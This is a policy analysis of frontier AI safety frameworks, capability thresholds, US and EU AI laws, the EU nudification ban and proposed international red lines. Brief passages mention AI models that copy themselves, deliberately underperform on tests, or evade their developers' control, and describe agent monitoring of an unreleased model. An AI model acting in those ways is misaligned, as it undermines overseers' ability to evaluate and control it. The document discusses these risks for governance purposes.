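Most of the large AI developers have published policies, usually called safety frameworks, that describe how capable a model must become before it needs stronger safeguards. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, lists twelve developers with such a policy in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Capability thresholds are one of the elements the policies share. A threshold applies to what a model can do, whatever its developer designed it for, so it avoids the main weakness of the export controls on hacking tools.

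Companies write these frameworks themselves and revise them often. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July 2026. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers its AI laboratory Google DeepMind, reached version 3.1 in April. OpenAI was rewriting its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) by August 2026, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

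### What the thresholds cover

| Threshold | Whom the model helps | What it helps them do | What the company then does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known weapons | People with basic technical training, such as a science degree | Make or obtain, then deploy, a chemical or biological weapon that could cause a catastrophe | Filters, vetted access, tests of the safeguards, security controls |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | A well-funded team with recent PhDs | Design and deploy a new weapon that could do as much harm as COVID-19 | At least the same protections for a wider range of uses, plus advice to policymakers |
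| OpenAI High, biology and chemistry | Novices with a basic relevant background | Create a known threat | Safeguards before release |
| OpenAI Critical, biology and chemistry | Experts, or nobody if the model works alone | Develop a very dangerous new threat, or carry out the whole process of making one | Safeguards during development too |
| OpenAI High, cyber | Not specified | Automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the search for useful flaws | Safeguards before release |
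| OpenAI Critical, cyber | Anyone who can state a goal, or nobody | Break into many well-defended critical systems, or carry out new kinds of attack from start to finish | Safeguards during development too |
| Google DeepMind, weapons (2025 wording) | People with low to medium resources | Cause additional expected harm on a severe scale | Mitigations and a recommended level of security |
| Google DeepMind, cyber (2025 wording) | Not specified | Carry out high-impact attacks that add expected harm on a severe scale | Mitigations and a recommended level of security |

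Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks both set separate thresholds for models that help novices make known weapons and models that help experts develop new ones. A model that helps novices is dangerous mainly because there are so many novices. Far fewer people could develop a new weapon, even with help, but defences against known weapons might not work against it.

Google DeepMind's weapons threshold also includes radiological and nuclear weapons. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the current version, also covers harmful manipulation, automated AI research and misalignment (an AI system pursuing goals its developers did not intend). In April 2026, the company added a second kind of level, the Tracked Capability Level, but only in some domains.

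Anthropic has no threshold for cyberattacks. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz understands the argument that a cyberattack alone may not be catastrophic enough to warrant one, but still finds the omission odd. In practice Anthropic restricts its models' hacking abilities, so its safeguards cover more than its thresholds do.

### What happens after a threshold

A company can keep a model that crosses any of these thresholds, and it usually sells access to the model, with safeguards that should make misuse harder.

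Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which was stricter on paper than its replacement, described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. In February 2026 the company replaced it with a set of its own plans and a set of recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow alone. Anthropic argues that if careful developers stop while careless ones continue, the careless ones will set the pace.

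This is a serious argument, and governments have made similar ones about weapons. Many states that joined the Geneva Protocol reserved the right to retaliate with gas because they did not want to be the only side without it. But the argument also gives every company a reason to continue for as long as one rival does. Anthropic has promised to delay development if it has a clear lead and cannot make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. The first condition will rarely be met, because Anthropic would have to be confident that no competitor was close.

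Some commitments apply regardless of what competitors do. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, gives the example of protections against chemical and biological weapons. These include classifiers, separate programs that check conversations and block dangerous ones.

### What "novel" is measured against

Detailed footnotes explain Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons. They describe a hypothetical team with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs from leading universities. A model crosses the threshold if it lets this team do work that, with only the best AI models of 2023, would require one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. The work includes designing the agent, testing it, preparing it for use and spreading it.

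The footnotes specify how much help counts, but the policy does not define "novel". The agent that poisoned Navalny in 2020 was similar to several listed Novichok agents but was not listed itself. A chemist might call it a minor variation, while a customs officer checking a list of names would call it new. Scientists have known about epibatidine for decades, but its alleged use as a poison was new. An evaluator could reasonably classify either agent as novel or not.

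This ambiguity hardly matters for chemicals, because the threshold also requires a weapon with consequences "comparable to or worse than those of COVID-19". The pandemic killed at least seven million people. The Iraqi attack on Halabja in 1988, probably the deadliest chemical attack on civilians, killed up to about 5,000 people. Chemicals do not spread from person to person, so it is hard to think of a chemical weapon that would meet the threshold, which in practice covers almost only biological weapons.

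OpenAI sets a lower bar, defining severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. An attack like Halabja would count. OpenAI also uses an older baseline. Its High threshold for biology and chemistry, quoted in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, compares the model's help with the tools available in 2021. Chatbots were not yet widely available then, so the comparison counts nearly all the help they give.

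None of these thresholds would cover help with a single assassination, whereas the Chemical Weapons Convention bans even a gram of poison kept for that purpose. The companies have usage rules for smaller crimes. A higher bar for the frameworks is reasonable as long as people understand that a model below the threshold may still be able to help a poisoner.

### The gap between novices and specialists

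The two Anthropic thresholds do not cover a model that could help a competent state programme make known weapons faster, or make new ones with fewer failures, without replacing a rare specialist. The company's March 2025 policy had a threshold closer to this case, for models that could "substantially uplift" the development work of moderately resourced state programmes.

Anthropic last changed the novel-weapons wording in May 2026, saying the change was meant to better track "the threat model of concern". Mowshowitz objects that the new version considers only whether a model can substitute for scarce experts and leaves out other ways it might help.

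The difference became important with Claude Mythos 5, a model Anthropic released in 2026. In the model's system card, which describes its abilities and safety tests, Anthropic judged that it did not cross the threshold for novel weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. Anthropic also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Under the March 2025 wording, that capability might have been enough to cross the threshold.

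One argument for the narrower wording is that almost any useful model speeds up a state laboratory a little, so a threshold based on speed alone would soon cover every good model. But a company that changes a definition while its models approach the threshold should also publish its judgment under the old wording.

### Who decides

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and what to do next. They then send their decision to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects most of the board. The board and the trust must also approve the assessment if the company relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk from competitors' models.

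The policy requires an outside review only when a model has crossed the threshold for automated research and the company has removed important information from the public report. The trust can also ask for one. Anthropic publishes the reviewers' findings, which may be critical of the company.

At OpenAI, an internal advisory group makes recommendations and the company's leaders decide, with oversight from a board committee. In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which worked on these assessments. But OpenAI says the team still exists, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

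Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, states also judge their own holdings first, but other states can demand explanations and, in principle, an inspection. Any state can block a change to the definition of a chemical weapon by voting against it. Anthropic's board, by contrast, can approve a new threshold after consulting the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust. The company updated its policy four times between the February 2026 rewrite and July, and three of those updates changed the wording of a threshold.

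Fast revision is useful because AI changes quickly, whereas states took 27 months after the Salisbury poisoning to add the Novichok agents to the Chemical Weapons Convention's lists. The treaty could work with slow-changing lists because its ban already covered chemicals that were not on them. A company framework usually has no broader rule behind its threshold, so rewording the threshold can remove a safeguard as well as change how a capability is classified.

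### Which models have crossed a threshold

Anthropic treats its strongest models as able to help a novice make a known weapon. In September 2026, it judged that Mythos 5.1 could "meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background synthesize a known weapon", but concluded "with some uncertainty" that the model could not replace rare experts in developing a new weapon.

Anthropic introduced stronger protections with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 as a precaution, because it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the capability threshold, though it had not established this. OpenAI took a similar approach two months later, when it treated its ChatGPT agent as having High capability in biology without definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm.

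The evidence on novel weapons depends more on studies in which people work with the model, though Anthropic also used automated tests. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the public evidence, points out how much the conclusion depends on these studies. To the reviewers' knowledge, the newest automated test for this threshold dated from May 2026. Studies with people may be more realistic, but they are slow, and Anthropic now releases models every few months.

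OpenAI rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, High in cybersecurity. In August 2026 it tested Astra, a model it had not yet released. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that after a few days of internal tests and advice from experts, the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. A model reaches that level if, for example, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help.

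OpenAI took precautions before this was settled. It paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, isolated the test environments and set up automatic monitoring of everything the model did as an agent. Constantin reports that the monitoring used about 20% extra computing power.

Google DeepMind uses early-warning tests for a similar reason. It describes applying some safety measures before a model reaches a threshold (Google DeepMind, 2025). The company had reported in August 2025 that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached the early-warning level for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

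In all these cases, uncertainty counts in favour of more safeguards, much as doubt about a person's reason for carrying a knife in public counts against them in England. But a court judges the knife carrier's reason, whereas an AI company mostly decides for itself whether its own evidence is good enough.

### A threshold met on expectation

Anthropic went further in November 2026, when it announced that it had met a threshold because of models that did not exist yet.

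This threshold concerns AI that can automate or dramatically speed up the work of large research teams. For now, Anthropic assesses it only for AI research. One way to meet it is for the company to "observe or expect" AI progress twice as fast as it has been, and would be, without much help from AI. It must also be plausible that automation explains much of the increase. Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. If models normally became nine times as capable each year by some measure, they would have to become 81 times (9 × 9) as capable in a year.

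The system card for Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, states that Anthropic did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". On 10 November, in a filing for its planned public share sale, the company reported that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both statements can be true, because the system card is about a single model and the filing is about where the company's research is going.

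METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up research at the company. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative because it might help competitors, and METR notes that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgment, which is still better than trusting only Anthropic's.

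A company can reasonably act on an expectation, because if AI is speeding up its own development, waiting for proof may leave the company little time to respond. The purpose test for chemicals has the same advantage, since it applies before anyone is hurt.

A company that wanted to avoid the threshold could also easily lower its expectation. The threshold has changed twice since February 2026. Under the July version, Anthropic would not count it as crossed if AI tools greatly sped up research but other causes slowed it by as much. Anthropic concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

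It probably helped that crossing the threshold did not oblige the company to stop. Instead, it has to pursue ambitious security research, keep and analyse detailed records of its AI development, test its models' behaviour systematically and publish reports that outsiders review. A company may find it easier to admit that it has crossed a threshold when it can manage the consequences.

According to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026), Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models on 30 November to let safety and security measures keep up. Its chief executive announced the pause in an essay. The threshold itself did not require a pause, although the policy lets the company pause whenever it thinks it should.

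### Ability in place of purpose

If regulators applied the general purpose criterion directly to general-purpose models, it would not separate dangerous models from safe ones. Developers usually have a lawful purpose, so nearly every commercial model would pass. If regulators judged users' purposes instead, every popular model would fail, because some of its millions of users mean harm. AI companies therefore assess what a model can do.

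| Part of the criterion | Closest counterpart in the frameworks | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic chemical | Model with a dangerous ability | The same model also has thousands of harmless abilities |
| Holder's purpose | The model's ability, then checks on users | The developer's purpose says little about what users will do |
| Types and quantities | Which abilities users can reach, how many users there are and what the filters block | Answers leave no stockpile to count |
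| Schedules | Fixed categories of risk | An unlisted chemical is still banned as a weapon, but an unlisted risk has no threshold |
| Duty to destroy weapons | Duty to add safeguards | The company keeps the dangerous model |

AI companies cannot distinguish a vaccine researcher from someone making a weapon by ability alone. They have to make that distinction later, when they decide who may use which abilities.

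Anthropic sells one model under two names. According to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards for biology and cybersecurity. Organisations doing beneficial work in biomedicine or cybersecurity can apply for Mythos. The application works much like the Chemical Weapons Convention's condition on types and quantities, because Anthropic can check whether the abilities an applicant wants fit its stated work (a water company, for example, has no obvious need for help with virology).

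Filters for everyone else have to be cruder. In August 2026 Anthropic changed Fable 5's filters to block about 85% fewer biology requests, because they were stopping too many harmless ones. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that the filters still blocked work with both peaceful and harmful uses, such as virology and toxicology. Like a family definition, this restriction covers new questions in those subjects without anyone having to judge the purpose of each one, but it also obstructs toxicologists with legitimate purposes.

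Sometimes a company does judge purpose case by case. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reports that the company blocked scientists who had used its models "in ways that could support biological weapons development". The word "could" is important because a series of questions is weaker evidence of purpose than a gas cylinder with tail fins. But a mistake also does less harm, because a researcher who loses access to a chatbot doesn't go to prison and can appeal or use another one.

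Safeguards can also fail without anyone noticing. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's filters for biological weapons did not run on 133 million chats from its contractors between May 2025 and April 2026. The company had classified the models correctly and promised the right protection, but for eleven months it did not check that the protection covered everyone. Contractors are presumably less likely than strangers to want a weapon, but the lapse shows that access controls need their own inspections, as the treaty's declarations do.

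### Risks that fit no category

AI company safety frameworks list specific dangerous capabilities, much as the Chemical Weapons Convention's Schedules list specific chemicals. The Convention also bans chemical weapons made from unlisted chemicals, but the frameworks have no equivalent general rule. If a model developed a dangerous ability outside the listed categories, no threshold would apply until the company revised its policy.

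The first version of OpenAI's framework, from 2023, had four categories (cybersecurity, weapons, persuasion and model autonomy) and a process for finding risks that nobody had yet identified, which OpenAI called "unknown unknowns". The 2025 version has three tracked categories: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Self-improvement had been part of the autonomy category, so by then the process had added no entirely new subject to the list.

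OpenAI also dropped persuasion from its tracked categories. Mowshowitz criticised the new version in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* for downgrading and excluding important risks. A few months later, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own framework. The two companies were looking at similar models and presumably much the same research, so their disagreement suggests that the categories depend partly on judgment about what a company can usefully manage.

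The 2025 framework has a second list, called Research Categories. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* describes these as emerging risks that nobody yet understands or measures well. They include models that copy themselves and models that deliberately do badly on tests. To become a tracked category, a risk must meet five criteria, one of which is that the company can measure it. This criterion is sensible because nobody can apply a threshold without a measurement, but it means that the harms people understand least take the longest to become tracked categories.

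Anthropic's policy comes somewhat closer to a catch-all clause. In its risk reports, the company must explain how it chooses which catastrophic risks to assess, and it must cover the listed ones "at a minimum". Its threshold for automated research also extends to fields such as energy, robotics and weapons development, where rapid progress could threaten international security. Neither provision sets a level at which an unlisted ability requires safeguards. In 2024, Anthropic rewrote the policy to add a threshold for AI research.

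Anthropic's treatment of hacking is perhaps the closest thing in use to a catch-all. The company restricts its models' cyber abilities even though its policy has no threshold for them, much as a government might guard an unlisted poison. But outsiders cannot tell what level of ability leads to the restrictions or hold the company to it.

A company could write a broader rule fairly easily. OpenAI already defines severe harm by deaths, injuries and economic damage, regardless of how they happen. It could promise to apply interim safeguards whenever it cannot rule out that a model would make such harm much more likely, whatever the method. This rule would do little to help testers find new dangers, because they would not know in advance what to look for, but once someone had found a danger, the company could not treat it as outside its rules.

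### Capability, risk and added risk

Most companies use capability thresholds because they can test a model's abilities before releasing it. The drawback is that two models with the same abilities may pose very different risks if one is available to anyone and the other only to 50 vetted laboratories.

A risk threshold would take this into account. Suppose a society accepts at most a 1 in 500 chance each year of a mass-casualty attack by a novice. If 100 novices a year seriously attempt one, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of succeeding without AI, the yearly risk is about 1 in 1,000. A model that makes each of them four times as likely to succeed raises the risk to about 1 in 250, which is above the limit. If filters block three quarters of these novices, who then try without the model, the risk falls to about 1 in 570. The company could therefore release the model only with the filters.

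The calculation is clear, but the numbers in it are invented, and nobody has good estimates. If only ten novices a year make an attempt, the risk from the same model without filters is about 1 in 2,500, well within the limit. Nobody knows whether ten or 100 is closer, partly because successful prevention and lack of interest look much the same from outside. A company under pressure to release a model could choose the lower number and defend it in good faith.

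Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung reasonably advise relying on capability thresholds and using risk estimates to help set them. Google DeepMind's 2025 wording combines the two, since the test is whether a model's help adds expected harm. Anthropic uses a capability threshold to decide when it needs a stronger argument for safety, then assesses the remaining risk with the safeguards in place.

The third approach counts only the risk a model adds, or marginal uplift. This prevents a company from restricting facts that are in every library, and it is the fairest measure of what one model changes. But the result depends on the baseline. If a company compares each model with the ones already on the market, it can approve a long series of releases that each look unimportant. If ten releases each raise an attacker's chance of success by 20% over the one before, together they multiply it by about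 six.

A fixed baseline prevents this because it counts the whole increase since a set date. OpenAI compares its models with the tools of 2021, and Anthropic compares its own with the models of 2023. But Anthropic can also justify going ahead partly by the risk that competitors already impose, and that baseline changes whenever a competitor releases something. The board and the trust must approve such decisions, which is a useful check. Anthropic has also promised to acknowledge when its models pose a significant risk in absolute terms, even if competitors' models make its own contribution look small.

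The best available rule for a danger as hard to estimate as a new weapon is probably a capability threshold with a fixed baseline, which applies as soon as the company cannot rule out the capability. Under this rule, companies will sometimes put safeguards on models that do not need them. They can loosen those safeguards later, as Anthropic did with its biology filters, but they cannot take back a model once they have published it for anyone to download.

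## Red lines and legal definitions for AI

An AI company can reword its own threshold with its board's agreement, but not a law. Since 2025 the European Union, California and New York have set their own definitions of dangerous AI, in laws and in an official code. Most of these definitions determine who must assess risks and publish reports. There are few outright prohibitions, and one of them concerns fake nude images rather than weapons.

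### The EU's list and its catch-all clause

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, which are roughly those that could harm society on a large scale. Companies can sign a voluntary Code of Practice to show how they comply. The Code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) applies only to these models, not to the AI systems that companies build with them. The EU's AI Office and national authorities began enforcing the Act on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

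CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that the code requires developers to always assess four "specified" risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must then look for other risks. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) describes how they compile a list of possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society before each major decision, such as releasing a model or starting a large training run.

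This second duty is a catch-all clause, which most company frameworks lack. If a model turned out to be good at causing accidents in chemical plants, its developer could not ignore the danger, even if no threshold mentioned it. But the clause only helps if the developer thinks of the risk.

The code also lets the developer decide how much risk is too much. Its aim, as published in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, is to ensure that systemic risks "are acceptable". A developer that finds a risk unacceptable has to reduce it and assess it again. The code doesn't specify how many deaths would make a risk unacceptable, so two companies could accept different risks from similar models. It is stricter about evidence. Developers will often have to use the best available methods unless they can conclusively rule out systemic risk with simpler ones.

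### Fifty people or a billion dollars

California's definition starts with the size of the harm. Under the State of California's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), known as SB 53, a catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also do one of the following:

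- give someone "expert-level assistance" with making a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or with releasing one
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with "no meaningful human oversight"
- evade the control of its developer or user

SB 53 therefore combines a severity test with a list of functions. It covers help with a weapon that nobody has invented yet, because it does not list particular weapons. It also does not define "chemical weapon", so a court might have to decide, as in *Bond*, whether the term's ordinary meaning includes an unfamiliar poison. The question would probably be easier than in *Bond*, since few people would hesitate to call a poison that had injured more than 50 people a chemical weapon.

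Past chemical attacks illustrate how high this threshold is. If an AI model had given expert help to the Douma attackers, the 43 deaths that investigators confirmed would not have met it by themselves, but the deaths and serious injuries together might have. The Tokyo subway attack would probably have met it because of its many injuries, but the poisonings in Salisbury and Amesbury would not have.

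The list of functions leaves out some serious harms. If a human hacker closely directed a model in an attack on a hospital network and 60 patients died, the incident would fall outside the definition, because a person was overseeing the model. Deaths caused by mass manipulation, which the EU's code covers, would also fall outside it. The words "single incident" also exclude a poisoner who kills ten people in each of six separate attacks.

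Another exclusion covers information that is available "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model (a general model that people can adapt to many tasks). Because other foundation models don't count as sources, a developer can't excuse its model's answers by pointing to a rival's chatbot, as it could under a definition that counts only the risk one model adds. A dangerous method still stops counting once someone publishes it elsewhere. The phrase resembles the "substantially similar" test in American drug law and may cause similar arguments. For example, a chemist and a lawyer could reasonably disagree about whether a new nerve agent is substantially similar to one in a published memoir.

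A model that crosses the line is still legal. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a safety framework that includes the capability thresholds they use to identify catastrophic risk. They choose those thresholds themselves. If they materially change the framework, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. A company could still weaken a threshold as its models approached it, but it would have to do so publicly.

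### How New York came to the same definition

New York's law originally set a higher bar. Its threshold for "critical harm" was at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that legislators then replaced the text and the governor signed the new version in March 2026. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* confirms that New York and California now define catastrophic risk in the same way.

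California lowered its own figure while SB 53 was before the legislature. One committee analysis by the California State Assembly describes a draft with a limit of 100 people, and another, from September 2025, gives 50. No natural boundary separates the two numbers, so legislators had to pick one.

A less visible change, in how likely a harm must be, probably matters more. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* notes that New York's earlier bill covered harm only if it was a "probable consequence" of what the developer did. Suppose a developer estimates a 2% chance that someone will use its model to kill hundreds of people. That harm is foreseeable, and most people would call the risk material, but it is not probable. A test of probability would exclude nearly every catastrophe that worries legislators, because these are usually unlikely but very harmful.

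The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* differs from California's law mainly in its procedures. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, whereas California generally allows 15 days. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Large developers must also have a current disclosure statement on file before operating a covered model in the state. The Act specifies that a fall in the value of shares is not property damage, so a stock market loss alone does not count as a catastrophe.

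### Compute thresholds

Both state laws apply only to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, counting any later training by the developer. The EU presumes that a model trained with more than a tenth of that amount poses systemic risk. A developer can contest this by arguing that its model is safe, and the European Commission can also designate smaller models as posing systemic risk.

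A compute threshold resembles the tonnage limits that decide which chemical plants a government must declare, rather than a definition of danger by name, family, function or purpose. Like those limits, it can miss small sources of danger. The drug-design software that proposed 40,000 toxic molecules was a small specialist program. SB 53 would not cover such software, because it uses far too little computing power and because the law applies only to models with broad training data and general output. A company could build a model solely to design poisons and have no duties under SB 53, although criminal laws might apply.

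The threshold also becomes less accurate over time, because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. Suppose a dangerous ability now takes 8 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations and that this number halves each year. After three years it would be 10<sup>26</sup>, and from then on a developer could produce the ability without crossing the threshold. California's legislators expected this and wrote in the law that smaller companies' models might pose significant catastrophic risk in future and that the state might then need more legislation.

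SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions of frontier models and covered developers every year, starting by January 2027. The department must consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law will apply to them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. It can recommend changes, but only the legislature can adopt them. The review does not have to cover the definition of catastrophic risk, perhaps because that definition is based on harms, such as 50 deaths, that will remain as serious as they are now.

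### The EU ban on nudification apps

"Nudification" apps turn ordinary photographs of people into fake nudes. Since 2 December 2026 the EU has banned AI systems that make realistic sexual images, video or audio of identifiable people without their explicit consent, and systems that make child sexual abuse material. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, reports that fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower limit for small businesses.

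Many image generators could make such pictures, so the drafters had to distinguish tools built for abuse from general tools that people can misuse. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the regulation that added the ban to the AI Act, does this with separate tests for providers, who supply a system, and deployers, who use it.

A provider breaks the ban if making this material is the system's "intended purpose". The AI Act judges intended purpose partly by the provider's instructions and advertising, so an app advertised as a way to make nude images of classmates is clearly covered. If this were the only test, the provider could call the same app an art tool to avoid the ban, much as sellers of designer drugs labelled their powders "not for human consumption".

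The provider also breaks the ban if the prohibited material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. This test applies whatever the provider says the system is for. It covers only material that users can obtain without significant technical modification. Safeguards might include removing images from the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering its output and acting on reports of misuse. Under the regulation, they must prevent the outcome or sufficiently reduce its likelihood, taking into account likely attempts to get around them.

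For users, the ban depends only on purpose. Someone who gets past a good filter to make a fake nude breaches it, but someone who uses a badly protected generator to draw landscapes does not, nor does someone who produces a prohibited image by accident.

| System | Provider | User |
|---|---|---|
| App sold for undressing photographs of other people | Banned, because of its purpose | Banned if used for that purpose |
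| General image generator that readily does the same | Banned, because it lacks adequate safeguards | Lawful for other pictures |
| General generator whose strong filters a user defeats | Lawful, if the provider corrects the problem | Banned |
| General model that someone retrains to make fake nudes and then supplies | Probably lawful for the original developer, banned for the person who supplies the retrained version | Banned if used for that purpose |

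The ban applies when a provider puts a system on the market or into service, and it does not stop developers from building the technical ability to make images. In April 2026 the German organisation AlgorithmWatch welcomed the planned ban but warned in *Addition to the AI Act* (Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann, 2026) that it must not cover legitimate uses. The final text exempts images made with the person's consent, and it permits medical uses even when a patient cannot consent, for example in an emergency. A tool intended for making nude images of consenting people must have a reliable way to collect and demonstrate their consent.

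The EU ban on AI nudification tools judges a specialised tool by its purpose and a general one by what it foreseeably does without adequate protection. This is probably the best working answer so far to the problem that a general-purpose model has no single purpose. The chatbot Grok shows why both tests are necessary. The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) reports that Grok users generated thousands of nude images of people, including minors, before the ban existed. Because Grok is a general assistant, a ban limited to purpose-built apps would not have covered it.

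Fake nudes are also easier to regulate than poisons. An official can look at an image and see what it depicts, though not whether the person consented. A regulator can give a system the same request 100 times and count the failures. The image itself is harmful, whereas a molecule designed by a model may turn out to be harmless, impossible to make or useless as a weapon.

### Enforcing the ban

The ban has been in force for only a few days, so there is no evidence yet of how well it works, but the scale of the problem is clearer. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They found that the sites depicted 50 members, 46 of them women, in deepfake pornography or associated them with it. Only eight members appeared in images that were still online. Another 22 were on "gateway" pages, which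 put a link to a nudification tool next to a politician's portrait or biography.

A gateway page doesn't have to contain an AI system, so a ban on AI systems may not cover it. Shultz and colleagues want the rules to cover these pages and the misuse of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They also want app stores, payment companies and web hosts to have duties, because much of the harm happens on small sites outside the EU that can easily ignore a European fine.

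The European Commission has started with the larger companies, asking Google, Apple and Meta what they are doing to keep nudification apps off their services, according to its *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. National authorities share enforcement of the ban with the AI Office. The Brussels Times reports that 81 members of the European Parliament raised concerns that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper framework for enforcement.

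The Commission's guidelines on the ban are still a draft, open for comment until 8 January 2027. Providers therefore already risk large fines under terms such as "reasonable and adequate" that officials are still explaining. The seller of an app for undressing strangers should know that the ban applies, but a company with an ordinary image generator and fairly good filters has less notice of whether those filters are enough.

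Britain has made it a crime to make or supply tools for generating purported intimate images. The Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) gives police guidance on the offences.

### Proposals for international red lines

The Global Call for AI Red Lines asked governments to agree on prohibitions by the end of 2026. Its organisers gave examples but did not draft a treaty. Some examples concern uses, such as giving AI control of nuclear weapons, and others concern behaviour, such as a system copying itself without permission. One example would prohibit deploying AI systems that help develop weapons of mass destruction or that violate the biological and chemical weapons treaties. Those treaties already cover unlisted agents, so a red line that referred to the treaties would also cover new agents.

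Governments will almost certainly miss the target. Al Jazeera reported that on 23 November 2026 UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, or by late 2027. Earlier that month, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. According to The Next Web, the signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" but set no common risk limits, and neither the United States nor China signed. Talks on autonomous weapons have gone a little further. After 13 years of discussion, governments agreed in November to start drafting rules but have not decided whether they will be binding, according to The Science Diplomat.

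The US Congress has not passed a law on the most advanced models. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals: Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, and the SAFE AI Act, which is still a discussion draft. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place. The MONITOR Act would also require approval before the release of an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. A power to block models is more flexible than a red line because officials can act on a danger that nobody foresaw, but it gives developers less warning of what the government will forbid.

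In Seoul in 2024, 16 AI companies promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk. In response, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by Raman, Madkour and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, recommends thresholds in eight categories, including weapons, cyberattacks, deception, discrimination and economic disruption. It advises policymakers to aim for thresholds that are "good, not perfect", since waiting for complete data would mean acting only after the harm. The breadth of the categories helps identify neglected risks but makes it difficult to set a single standard. For example, the number of deaths can describe an attack with a biological weapon but is a poor measure of discrimination.

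### Precise lines and lasting ones

Supporters of red lines want them to be precise enough to verify. If a line is vague, every government can claim to comply with it, as Russia did when it read "law enforcement" broadly enough to include its aerosol. Other states then have to argue about what the line means before they can argue about the evidence. Similarly, California's reviewers must consider external verifiability because a test that only the developer can apply depends on the developer's honesty.

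One objection to precise red lines is that they go out of date. Compute thresholds are the clearest AI example. In arms control, the Novichok entries in the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules did not cover the agent used to poison Navalny in 2020. People who want to evade a precise line also know exactly how far they can go.

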